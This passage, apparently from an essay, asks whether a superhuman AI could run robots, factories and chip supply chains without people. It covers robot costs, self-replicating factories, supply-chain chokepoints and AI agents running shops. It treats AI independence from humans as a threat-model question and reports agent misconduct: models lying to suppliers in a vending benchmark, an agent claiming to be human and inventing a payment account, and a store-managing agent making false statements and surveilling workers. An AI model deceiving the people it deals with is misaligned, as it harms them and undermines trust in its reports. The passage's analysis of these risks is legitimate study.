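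These robots have no hands and do a simple job, so poor dexterity can't explain their slow spread. Their slow spread is evidence that upkeep can hold back a machine that works. This would apply less to a superhuman AI if robots could maintain other robots, because the labour cost that Lee suspects would shrink, though the robots would still use up motors, gears and batteries.

Battery life matters less indoors. According to a post on a Japanese blogging site, which Maxam cites, Xiaomi's robots recharged twice during their eight-hour shift, about every three hours. A factory can have spare robots, swap batteries or run a power cable to the machine. A robot repairing a line on a remote hillside has none of these options, and the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge.

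### Numbers and prices

Humanoid production is growing fast, as the new plants at UBTech and XPENG suggest. Denain and Rivière estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The market researcher Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). For the first half of the year, Counterpoint counted just over 22,000, while its rival IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026).

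Few of these machines do factory work. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in parks, shops and similar places, and Denain and Rivière think buyers have mostly wanted humanoids for research or marketing. The totals are therefore better evidence of how many robots industry can make than of how useful those robots are.

CGTN (2026) gives IDC's figures for 2025 as about 18,000 robots and $440 million in revenue, or roughly $24,000 per robot. Prices vary widely. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, while Rivière and Denain list Figure's full-size robot at $130,000. Binder expects full-size humanoids to cost tens of thousands of dollars if they are made in the same volumes as cars, since the two use similar parts. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from $100,000 and assumes that the cost falls by a fifth each time production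 doubles. On his assumptions, the cost would reach $30,000 after between five and six doublings, or about a fortyfold increase in production.

Denain and Rivière ask how fast output could rise if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand soared. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. The world makes about 3 million of one type, the planetary reducer, each year. At six per robot, the entire supply would be enough for 500,000 humanoids. Suppliers can expand, and Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, with 5 to 10 million plausible. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), which assumes no such shock, forecasts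 about half a million.

Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's latest design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers did the same, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. However, the Epoch AI estimate assumes ordinary human managers and workers, and leaves out robots that help build robots.

### The payback sum

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks, because $30,000 buys 1,000 hours of that worker's time. This assumes a robot that matches a person's speed and never stops. More generally, the payback time in hours is

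*T* = *C* / (*w* × *s* × *u* − *m*)

where *C* is the price of the robot, *w* the hourly wage it replaces, *s* its speed relative to a person, *u* the share of the time it is working, and *m* the average hourly cost of repairs and human help.

At a third of human speed and 50 per cent uptime, the robot saves $5 an hour instead of $30. It takes 6,000 hours, or about 36 weeks, to pay for itself before any repairs. If repairs cost $2 an hour, the payback time rises to 60 weeks. If a person on the same wage also has to help for a tenth of the robot's running time, that adds $1.50 an hour and raises the payback time to more than two years. If the person had to help for a third of the running time, the robot would never pay for itself, because the helper could do the work just as quickly alone.

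A robot with a short service life may never recover its price. The slow robot saves $840 a week, so if it wears out after six months, it will have saved less than $22,000, against a price of $30,000. If it also had to go back to the factory every week, as in Lee's example, at $1,000 a trip, it would lose money for as long as it ran. A robot that worked at human speed almost without a break would save about $5,000 a week, enough to cover the same repair bill and recover its price in under two months. Better control can therefore make up for a fragile body, provided that the faster work doesn't wear it out sooner.

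Actual estimates are less optimistic than Binder's. Aitu expects its fabric-handling robot to pay for itself in about 18 months, and Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) quotes a BMW manager admitting that the humanoid being tested at the company's South Carolina plant is slower than people.

In a self-sufficient AI's economy, each robot would have to do more work over its lifetime than it takes to make and maintain a robot, including all the parts. This test replaces savings on wages, since the AI would have no wages to save. The slow robot that lasts six months does as much work as a person does in about 730 hours. If replacing it took more work than that, the number of robots would shrink, even if they were cheap in dollars. With production of 10 million robots a year, the workforce would be 30 million if each robot lasted three years,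 but only 5 million if each lasted six months.

### What superhuman control would leave unsolved

A superhuman AI would probably remove most of the failures in the 2026 trials. It could see that a part had slipped, work out a new grip and try again, and it could take over from the remote operators. It should also get more work out of damaged machines. Rivière and Denain describe a controller from the company SkildAI that adapts within moments to jammed motors and missing limbs. Careful handling and well-timed maintenance would make robots last longer. But the AI would still need better hardware, because no controller can stop gears from wearing, add energy to a battery or respond to a force that no sensor measures.

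The AI could also change the work to suit its robots. Brooks himself notes that shippers adopted soft packaging partly because suction cups can grab it easily, so warehouse robots needed no fingers. Binder suggests mounting tools directly on robot arms instead of making robots grip handles meant for people. Lee doubts that robots will match human hands soon, but concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if machines had bigger knobs. Carmakers are already questioning whether robots need a human shape. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs, and Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem".

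The same approach could make repair easier. If engineers built a pump as a module that slides out on rails, a robot with a simple gripper could swap it for a spare and carry the broken one to a workshop, where fixed machines could strip and rebuild it. Robots would not have to loosen rusted bolts behind pipes, but the plant would need more spares and more space.

This works best for plants that don't exist yet. Today's mines, power stations and cable ducts are designed for people to work in, and rebuilding them would mean doing construction work in awkward places. An AI that took them over would need either robots that could work in the existing spaces or people to convert them.

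## Making every part: supply chains, chips and unwritten know-how

A robot that can replace a broken pump still needs something to make the spare. A self-sufficient AI would have to make every part of every machine it uses, including the machines that make the parts. It isn't obvious that this is possible even in principle, because machines would have to build others as complex as themselves.

### Constructor, copier and description

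NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), the chapter that contains the lunar factory design, also reviews past objections to self-replicating machines. One was that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. For example, no number of cars could make the assembly line that built them. Another was that a machine would need a description of itself to work from. Because the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

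The mathematician John von Neumann found a way out of this regress in the 1940s. His machine uses its description twice. A constructor reads it as instructions and builds whatever it describes. A copier then duplicates the description without interpreting it and gives the duplicate to the new machine, so the description never has to describe itself.

*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) restates the scheme in symbols. Here *d*(*X*) is the description of a machine *X*, and an arrow means "produces".

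- The constructor *A* builds what it reads about: *A* with *d*(*X*) → *X*.
- The copier *B* duplicates what it is given: *B* with *d*(*X*) → *d*(*X*).
- A machine *D* that contains both does both jobs: *D* with *d*(*X*) → *X* with *d*(*X*).

Since *X* can be any machine, it can be *D* itself. Given *d*(*D*), the machine builds another *D* with its own copy of *d*(*D*), so the new machine can repeat the process. This requires both the constructor and the copier, because a constructor given only its own description would build a second constructor that has no description, and a copier alone would only produce more descriptions.

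The copier's job is already easy for AI models, because a model is a file of numbers that any computer can copy to another server. Building the server is the constructor's job, and people still do most of it.

Von Neumann proved that his design works on a grid of cells, each of which changes state according to its neighbours. He described a physical version only informally. In it, a machine with an arm moves about in a "sea" of spare parts, following instructions on a tape. It picks up parts, throws back the ones it doesn't need and joins the rest into a new machine. It then gives the new machine a copy of the tape and switches that machine on. NASA points out that the sea supplies exactly the parts the machine needs, already made. Von Neumann therefore answered the objections in principle, but left open whether a machine could make its own parts.

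### NASA's lunar factory

The lunar factory that the NASA team designed in the summer of 1980 would have to make its parts from lunar soil. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a "seed" of 100 tonnes, roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon. Some robots would melt the ground into paving slabs while others strip-mined the soil around the site. Inside, a chemical plant would extract the useful elements, a workshop would cast and cut them into parts, and more robots would assemble the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts. Freitas and Zachary assumed that the factory would make its own weight in machinery every year, and they called their figures for the components crude estimates.

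They also divided the problem of closure into several parts:

- **Materials closure:** the system can obtain every chemical element it needs from its surroundings.
- **Energy closure:** it can generate enough power, in the right form, to build a copy of itself.
- **Parts closure:** it can make every component, including those of the machines that make components.
- **Information closure:** it can direct all this work without outside instructions.

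In each case the system has to make enough, and make it fast enough to replace what wears out.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had settled for 90 to 96 per cent closure of materials. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the NASA team aimed for 100 per cent closure of materials, parts and energy, but not necessarily of information, because people on Earth could direct the factory by remote control. A superhuman AI with the necessary know-how could direct the factory instead, but its intelligence alone would not provide closure of materials, parts or energy.

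The NASA design included a chip plant with an estimated mass of 7 tonnes, which looks very low today. A single lithography machine of the kind that prints the finest circuits onto chips weighs more than 100 tonnes, which is more than the whole seed. Robots on the Moon could work with much cruder chips, but an AI that ran on them would need many more chips and far more power.

Parts closure can fail because every new part may require new tools, which have parts of their own. Suppose a factory's design starts with *N* kinds of part, and making each kind adds *r* further kinds to the list on average. The full list is then

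*N*(1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …) = *N* / (1 − *r*), provided that *r* is less than 1.

With 10,000 kinds of part and *r* = 0.5, the list ends at 20,000. With *r* = 0.9 it ends at 100,000, and if *r* is 1 or more it never ends. Freitas and Zachary note that industry on Earth as a whole clearly passes this test, since it makes all its own machines. They did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. Good engineering can shrink such an economy, for example by using the same motor or screw in many machines, and an AI that could redesign everything at once would have an advantage in doing this.

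### What physical machines have copied

The best-known attempt at a self-copying machine is RepRap, a desktop 3D printer that prints many of its own parts. *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* reports that the first version made 48 per cent of the parts for a copy of itself, not counting fasteners, and that the copy then printed one of its own parts. The designers thought the share could reach 67 per cent fairly soon, and 94 per cent with tools for printing resin, rubbery plastic and conductive metal. The RepRap project later gave a figure of about 70 per cent on its website, and it expects future versions to make their own circuitry, though not their chips.

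Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) estimated in *RepRap* that about 4,500 of the printers had appeared in two and a half years. But hobbyists had to buy the parts the printers couldn't make and assemble the machines themselves.

Researchers at Columbia University have built robots with the opposite strengths. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a module with two motors, a battery, a small computer and magnets at both ends. Five modules make a robot called a seal. A person steered one seal towards five loose modules, which stuck to it one after another. The new modules folded into a second seal, and a programmed twisting motion separated the two. The team also did this with a three-module robot. Each demonstration succeeded once, and nobody has tested whether the offspring can reproduce. The robots make none of their own parts, so they resemble the NASA team's robot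 that copies itself by plugging in a fuse.

### The last few per cent

A factory that makes 96 per cent of itself sounds almost independent, but its remaining needs grow as fast as it does. If a 100-tonne factory has 96 per cent closure by mass, each copy needs 4 tonnes of imports. After ten doublings there are 1,024 factories, 1,023 of which are copies, so the total is 4,092 tonnes. In general, a factory of mass *m* with closure *c* imports

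*m*(1 − *c*)(2ⁿ − 1)

over *n* doublings.

| Closure by mass | Imports per copy | Total after 10 doublings | Total after 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10,230 tonnes | 10.5 million tonnes |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 4,092 tonnes | 4.2 million tonnes |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 1,023 tonnes | 1.05 million tonnes |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 102 tonnes | 105,000 tonnes |

Better closure gains little time for a growing factory. Going from 96 to 99 per cent cuts imports to a quarter, but they return to their earlier level after the factory doubles in size twice more. A factory that isn't growing still needs imports. If its parts last ten years on average, the 96 per cent factory must import 0.4 tonnes a year to replace the ones it can't make.

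*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) found the same problem in a model of lunar industry. The industry would start with less than 8 tonnes of equipment that could not copy itself. This equipment would make cruder machines, which would then make better ones. The share of electronics made on the Moon would be 90 per cent in the third generation of equipment, then 95, 99 and 100 per cent in the next three. Earth would have to send only 12 to 41 tonnes in total. If the Moon never made its own chips, however, the shipments would grow exponentially, and within a few decades even these tiny parts would cost too much to launch.

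The parts a factory would import are usually the hardest to make. Freitas and Zachary call them "vitamin parts" and give microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. They weigh little, but making them takes a large and specialised industry. A factory can make a metal bracket with metal, a mould and a furnace, but to make an advanced chip it needs a lithography machine with almost perfectly smooth mirrors, as well as machines to polish those mirrors and instruments to measure them. In the formula for parts closure, these components have a high *r*. A factory with 96 per cent closure by mass may therefore still have most of the difficult engineering to do. Metzger and colleagues expect that robots will eventually build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth, but they assume this rather than demonstrate it.

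Light parts such as chips are easy to store, which would help. If each robot needed 100 grams of chips, 100 tonnes would be enough for a million robots, so an AI could keep building robots for years after losing its chip suppliers. But its data centres would also need replacement chips, and Cotra's dropped-dead test requires the AI to keep going indefinitely, which no stockpile would allow.

Materials closure also gets much harder as it nears completion. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each tonne of machinery. For any one element, the amount in tonnes is *O* / (*E* × *I*), where *O* is the element's share of the machinery, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction of it that the factory extracts. If machinery is 1 per cent copper, the soil is 0.01 per cent copper and the factory extracts 93 per cent of that copper, each tonne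 of machinery takes about 108 tonnes of soil. The factory can extract the other elements from the same soil, so the total is the largest amount needed for any one element.

They found that 2 to 14 tonnes of lunar soil per tonne of machinery would give more than 90 per cent closure. Full closure took 2,984 tonnes of soil per tonne of machinery for a factory that used 84 elements in the same proportions as American industry, but only 45 tonnes for the NASA design, which used 18. The figures would be lower on Earth, where ores are much richer than lunar soil. Still, a designer who can do without rare elements needs far less digging, and more intelligence should help with this kind of problem.

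### From quartz to a working AI

Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, a 2026 map of AI's physical supply chain, divides the chain into 109 stages in 15 countries. It marks 32 of the stages as chokepoints, where one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

The chip supply chain begins with quartz. Refineries turn relatively ordinary quartz into polysilicon, an extremely pure form of silicon. Wafer makers then melt the polysilicon in crucibles that require the purest quartz, which comes mainly from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. They grow the molten silicon into a single crystal, often 30 centimetres across and a metre or more long, and slice it into thin, smooth wafers.

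The University of Illinois' *AI hardware* explains how a wafer becomes chips. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive layer, shine a pattern onto it and wash away the parts the light has weakened. They then expose the wafer to a substance that changes only the bare silicon, and remove the rest of the layer. They build up transistors and wiring by repeating these steps with different patterns and substances. Finally, they cut the wafer into chips.

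The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. One machine costs $200 million, according to an exhibition text from the London School of Economics. Each machine produces the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. ASML depends on two German companies, Zeiss for mirrors and TRUMPF for lasers. Applied Materials, Lam, TEL and KLA supply most of the other equipment in a chip plant, including the machines that etch the silicon and deposit new layers on it.

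Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips but has no chip plants, so the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the chips. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes TSMC as also central to advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Only a few Korean and American companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Other factories then mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers. These factories use so many components that this part of the supply chain is hard to trace, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), though some of the work takes place in Mexico and other countries close to the data centres.

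The servers then need buildings and electricity. *AI for AI* (2026) reports that American data centres used 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 and more than 200 in 2025, or 4.8 per cent of the country's demand. Texas's main grid operator expects data centres for AI and cryptocurrency to add 33 gigawatts by 2031, more than a third of its record demand. The equipment needed to supply this power is scarce. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) cites reports of shortages of gas turbines and grid transformers, and Globaia says customers wait years for large transformers.

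Automation varies greatly along this chain. Chip plants are among the most automated stages, because machines process the wafers and carry them between stations. Lee supposes that most routine tasks there are already automated and that people stay mainly because the machines sometimes need fixing. Even so, TSMC employs more than 80,000 people and ASML more than 40,000, including the engineers who develop new products. At the least automated end, builders and electricians put up data centres and power lines largely by hand. Globaia lists the companies and sites at each stage, but not the number of workers or the share of work done by machines.

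### Where does the AI's supply chain end?

Some of the links on Globaia's map are unexpected. The supply chain for the insulating film in Nvidia's processors goes back to Brazilian sugarcane. Steel mills in Ukraine used to supply much of the world's neon, which chipmakers use in lasers. The mills collected it as a by-product of separating oxygen from air, and no company would run a steel mill just for the neon. An AI that took over only the industries that obviously serve it would also need parts of many others.

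Links like these make it hard to draw the boundary that Collier asked about in Cotra and Lee's debate. Many suppliers also depend on other customers. A company that makes valves for chip plants may sell most of its valves to food and drug factories, and without those sales it might be unable to afford its own equipment.

An AI economy could simplify its supply chains somewhat. It wouldn't need sugar, so it could make the film from something else. It could separate neon from air on purpose, though that would take more resources. It could also stop making almost all consumer goods and use the freed machines for itself. But each substitution would take engineering and new equipment, and the AI would have to make thousands of them before its stocks ran out. It would be much easier to make them gradually, while people were still running the old supply chain.

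Individual factories would not have to be self-sufficient. Metzger and colleagues point out that no business on Earth copies itself from raw materials, and that a single site could make chips for all the others. Closure would therefore have to hold only for the machine economy as a whole. If only one site made chips, though, losing it would affect all the others.

In her post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that AI companies could take over the work of suppliers that are slow to automate. Google already designs its own AI chips, and AI helps with some chip design. But Google still relies on TSMC to manufacture its chips, and no company has come close to carrying out all 109 stages itself.

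### If the chipmakers vanished

Even an AI that owned every machine in the supply chain might not know how to run them. Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan look after very specific things, such as the settings that stop one particular machine from developing a fault, and much of what they know isn't in any textbook.

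Such details matter because small error rates compound over many steps. Suppose a chip goes through 1,000 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins it. If each step succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of the chips work. At 99.9 per cent, only 37 per cent do. A newcomer who followed the manual well enough to get each step right 99 per cent of the time would produce about one working chip in 23,000.

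Nobody can run Lee's experiment, but attempts to make chips in new countries come closest to it. TSMC announced a plant in Arizona in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 its chairman at the time, Mark Liu, postponed the start to 2025 because there were not enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and said TSMC would send technicians from Taiwan. But the plant began volume production at the end of 2024, and TSMC said the share of working chips was comparable to that of its Taiwanese plants.

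Unwritten know-how was therefore an obstacle in Arizona, but TSMC overcame it within a few years. This was a much easier case than Lee's, because the experts were alive and could travel. Collier says a shortage of people with the right training comes up whenever Americans discuss bringing chip production home. Lee suspects the main bottleneck may be passing on know-how, though he also mentions that Taiwanese workers may be more willing to work night shifts.

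An AI could sometimes copy a working plant without fully understanding it. Under a policy called Copy Exactly, Intel's engineers reproduce a plant's equipment and settings as closely as they can, without first establishing which details matter. This method only works while the AI can get identical equipment and materials, and it doesn't help when a machine develops a fault that the original never had.

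### Cotra's two replies

Cotra argued that AI systems would probably have learned the work before anyone vanished, since companies would make money by training them to do it. Lee wasn't sure how much money, because a chip plant would save thousands of salaries but might not run much faster without people. Collier and Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more plants. TSMC already struggles to meet demand for AI chips, and trained staff are hard to find.

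This is convincing for TSMC, but less so for a company with 50 employees that makes one chemical for chip plants. Collier noted that there may be less incentive to automate many of the suppliers further up the chain. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to deal with this problem. A robot that had learned a very wide range of physical tasks could take on an obscure job without anyone having to pay for special training. That seems plausible for the physical movements, but it is less clear for unrecorded knowledge that only a few people have, such as how to tell that a batch of the chemical is about to go bad.

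Her other reply is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out what it didn't know. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. A superhuman AI should be far better at this than the people in Lee's thought experiment, so it would probably need less time than the decades he estimates. But an advanced wafer spends about three months in a chip plant, so an AI that waited for finished chips before each new attempt would get only about four attempts a year. It could speed things up by testing wafers partway through, trying many settings at once and choosing more informative experiments. It would still need to finish some wafers, and it might damage machines that it could not yet replace.

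How much know-how the AI would have to rediscover depends largely on how much it could learn while people still worked in the factories. If AI systems had worked beside the staff for years, with access to machine logs and video of every repair, they could have asked about anything they didn't understand. Cotra's ten-year forecast assumes something like this, with companies automating physical production and software at the same time. If a superhuman AI appeared before most plants had robots, and then lost the workers, it would have to rely much more on experiment.

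### How many people does AI depend on now?

Cotra gave no calculation for her guess that AI now depends on tens of millions of people. Nobody appears to have published the detailed map she would like to see. Globaia's map comes closest, but it doesn't show workers.

A rough calculation suggests that most of these people work outside the companies usually named in accounts of AI. Globaia's chain includes more than 100 companies. If 100 companies each employed 60,000 people, roughly the average of TSMC and ASML, the total would be 6 million. To reach tens of millions, the count has to include workers at many of their suppliers, along with the people who provide transport, electricity and food.

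The answer also depends on how one counts workers who serve both data centres and other customers. Cotra's count includes everyone whose death would affect the AIs, so most of the workers who maintain a shared power line belong in it. The line needs about the same repairs whether it supplies a data centre alone or a city as well. Assigning workers by electricity use would give data centres less than 5 per cent of America's power workers, because they use less than 5 per cent of its electricity, but the grid would probably fail if the other 95 per cent of those workers disappeared.

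Some people work on AI outside the physical supply chain. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes research on workers who prepare training data and check what AI systems produce, often for one-off payments through online platforms. Today's methods of improving AI need these workers, but existing models would keep running without them.

A total would also hide how much more AI depends on some people than on others. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* cites a warning from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that overall market shares can understate dependence on inputs that are hard to replace. Headcounts can likewise understate dependence on people who are hard to replace. AI could probably survive longer after losing a million construction workers than after losing the much smaller number of people at Zeiss who make the mirrors for ASML's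 machines, because nobody else makes those mirrors.

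## Running an enterprise for months without supervision

An AI that owned every robot and chip plant it needed would still have to run them as one enterprise. A robot's controller gets feedback on each movement almost at once, but a manager who gives the only spare transformer to one plant instead of another may not find out for a year whether that was right.

Suppose a plant needs bearings that take four months to arrive. Its manager has to order them before the old ones wear out, schedule a shutdown for the week they come, and agree with the supplier on what happens if the delivery is late. If two production lines need them, the manager also decides which line gets the first set. When the supplier has promised delivery "next week" five times, somebody has to notice that the plan has failed. A year later, somebody has to remember why the plant chose those bearings, or it may go back to a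 kind that broke before. An AI that owned its suppliers would need fewer contracts, but it would still have to do the planning, monitoring and record-keeping.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

The best-known test of such work is *Vending-Bench 2* by Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents (models that act through software tools) by letting them run businesses. The agent gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

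Memory is a large part of the difficulty. Over the year, an agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that AI models read and produce. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent can see at most 69,000 tokens at a time, about a thousandth of that output. The agent has to keep everything else in notes and reminders, and remember to look them up.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the best result on the leaderboard, finishing with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Sol came close with $14,428. Sol's year cost $104 in computing fees, compared with $810 for Astra's. Scores have risen quickly. Grok 4.3 ended its year with $35, less than it started with, while Grok 4.7 ended with $10,537. Several models, including GPT-6 Sol, made part of their money by lying to suppliers.

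The highest-scoring models work steadily throughout the year, so staying on the job is no longer their main problem. They are still poor traders. The test-maker estimates that a good strategy would earn more than $60,000, about four times Astra's result.

Claude Fable 5.2, from the AI company Anthropic, is one of the strongest models overall but came only 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it recognised the test and remembered the paper that describes it. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question, and it placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its score may therefore understate how well it would run a real machine. But an AI running a factory would be dangerous if it mistook a real emergency for a test.

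### Shops with real customers

In 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* moved the experiment into the company's San Francisco office, where an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office chat system. In a follow-up report, also called *Project Vend* (2025), the company said that Claudius had lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let mischievous employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. It also invented a payment account, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures*.

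In the second phase, Claudius got newer models, a customer database, a view of its inventory and a second AI agent as its chief executive. The business spread to three locations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that it finally turned a profit, though Claudius still made legal mistakes and people could still manipulate it. Sales stayed small, and CalcSnippets' *Project Vend’s Phase Two* cites a progress report that put the quarter's revenue at $2,649, against a target of $15,000.

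Other early trials went worse. Futurism reports that an agent given $1,000 to run a kiosk at The Wall Street Journal's offices bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Andon Labs conceded in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with staff regularly stepping in.

In April 2026 it opened a full shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and put an agent called Luna in charge. Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also muddled their schedules and, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), ordered too many candles. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies,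 Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that Luna also made false statements about the shop and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The shop took in only about $2,000 in its first weeks.

People do all the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves. The company's cafés work the same way. Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent there delegates purchasing, logistics and customer messages to other agents, and that it screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers itself when one café needed a barista. According to the tracking site Distill Intelligence, a second AI manager, Mona, has made 44,000 Swedish kronor (a few thousand dollars) in sales.

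Newer models have not yet made much difference outside the simulator. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began reporting results in December 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google think up their own businesses and run them with real money. The 15 listed at first had made 12 sales between them and had all lost money, $2,742 in total. They'd had little time to find customers, so this is weak evidence about what they could do in a year.

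It is also evidence about a skill that matters less here, because a self-sufficient AI would have no shoppers to attract and no employees asking for discounts. Luna's candle purchases and muddled schedules are more worrying, because a factory stops working if it buys the wrong things or has nobody in place to unload them.

### How long a task can an AI finish alone?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* offers a broader measure. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have an AI agent attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people took. The "50 per cent time horizon" is the human completion time at which that chance is one half. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent can work unsupervised.

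These horizons have grown faster than expected. At the start of 2026 the longest was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that she had forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours almost at once, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives new measurements that include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

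The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that this changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Real work seems to be much harder than the test, whose tasks are self-contained and have answers a program can check. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) relays figures from inside OpenAI, where agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They also completed 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of the time at complex code for running models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80 per cent success and finds that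 extrapolations from the test are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap probably comes from comparing different kinds of work, but at the current doubling time a factor of 33 would still mean a delay of about a year and a half.

AI models are particularly weak at judgment. The evaluators asked models to design new tests of AI, and the evaluators' staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers train models mostly on problems whose answers software can check, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction or an investment was a good idea. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects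 of an employee. So AI may learn to schedule a plant's work, which has a measurable output, well before it learns to decide which plant to build.

### Half the time is a long way from always

A 50% success rate is impressive for a programmer's assistant, because the programmer can throw away the failures. Running a power grid requires far greater reliability. Grid planners in North America commonly aim for a power shortage on no more than one day in ten years.

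A rough calculation shows how far apart these standards are. The curve that gives the time horizon has the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the length of the task, *h* the 50 per cent horizon and *b* the steepness of the decline. Suppose *h* is 40 hours and the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on 8-hour tasks, which makes *b* about 0.86. Then it reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and 99.9 per cent on tasks of less than one minute.

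Those last two numbers are unreliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, so a smooth curve fits short tasks badly. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. It does expect horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate. If so, the agent in the example would go from 12 minutes to a working week at 99 per cent reliability in a little over two years. A manager who did one such job a week would still fail about once every two years, which is tolerable for a late delivery but not for a wrecked turbine.

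### Errors and repairs

In a long-running enterprise, later decisions also build on earlier ones. If each of 1,000 decisions is right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance that all are right is 37 per cent, the same as for a chip that goes through 1,000 equally reliable processing steps. But a ruined layer usually ruins the chip, whereas a manager can cancel a mistaken order or rewrite a bad schedule.

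Let *e* be the chance of an error in each decision and *r* the share of errors that the enterprise catches and repairs. The chance of no lasting error in *n* decisions is then

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

| Decisions that are right | Errors caught and repaired | No lasting error in 1,000 decisions | No lasting error in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
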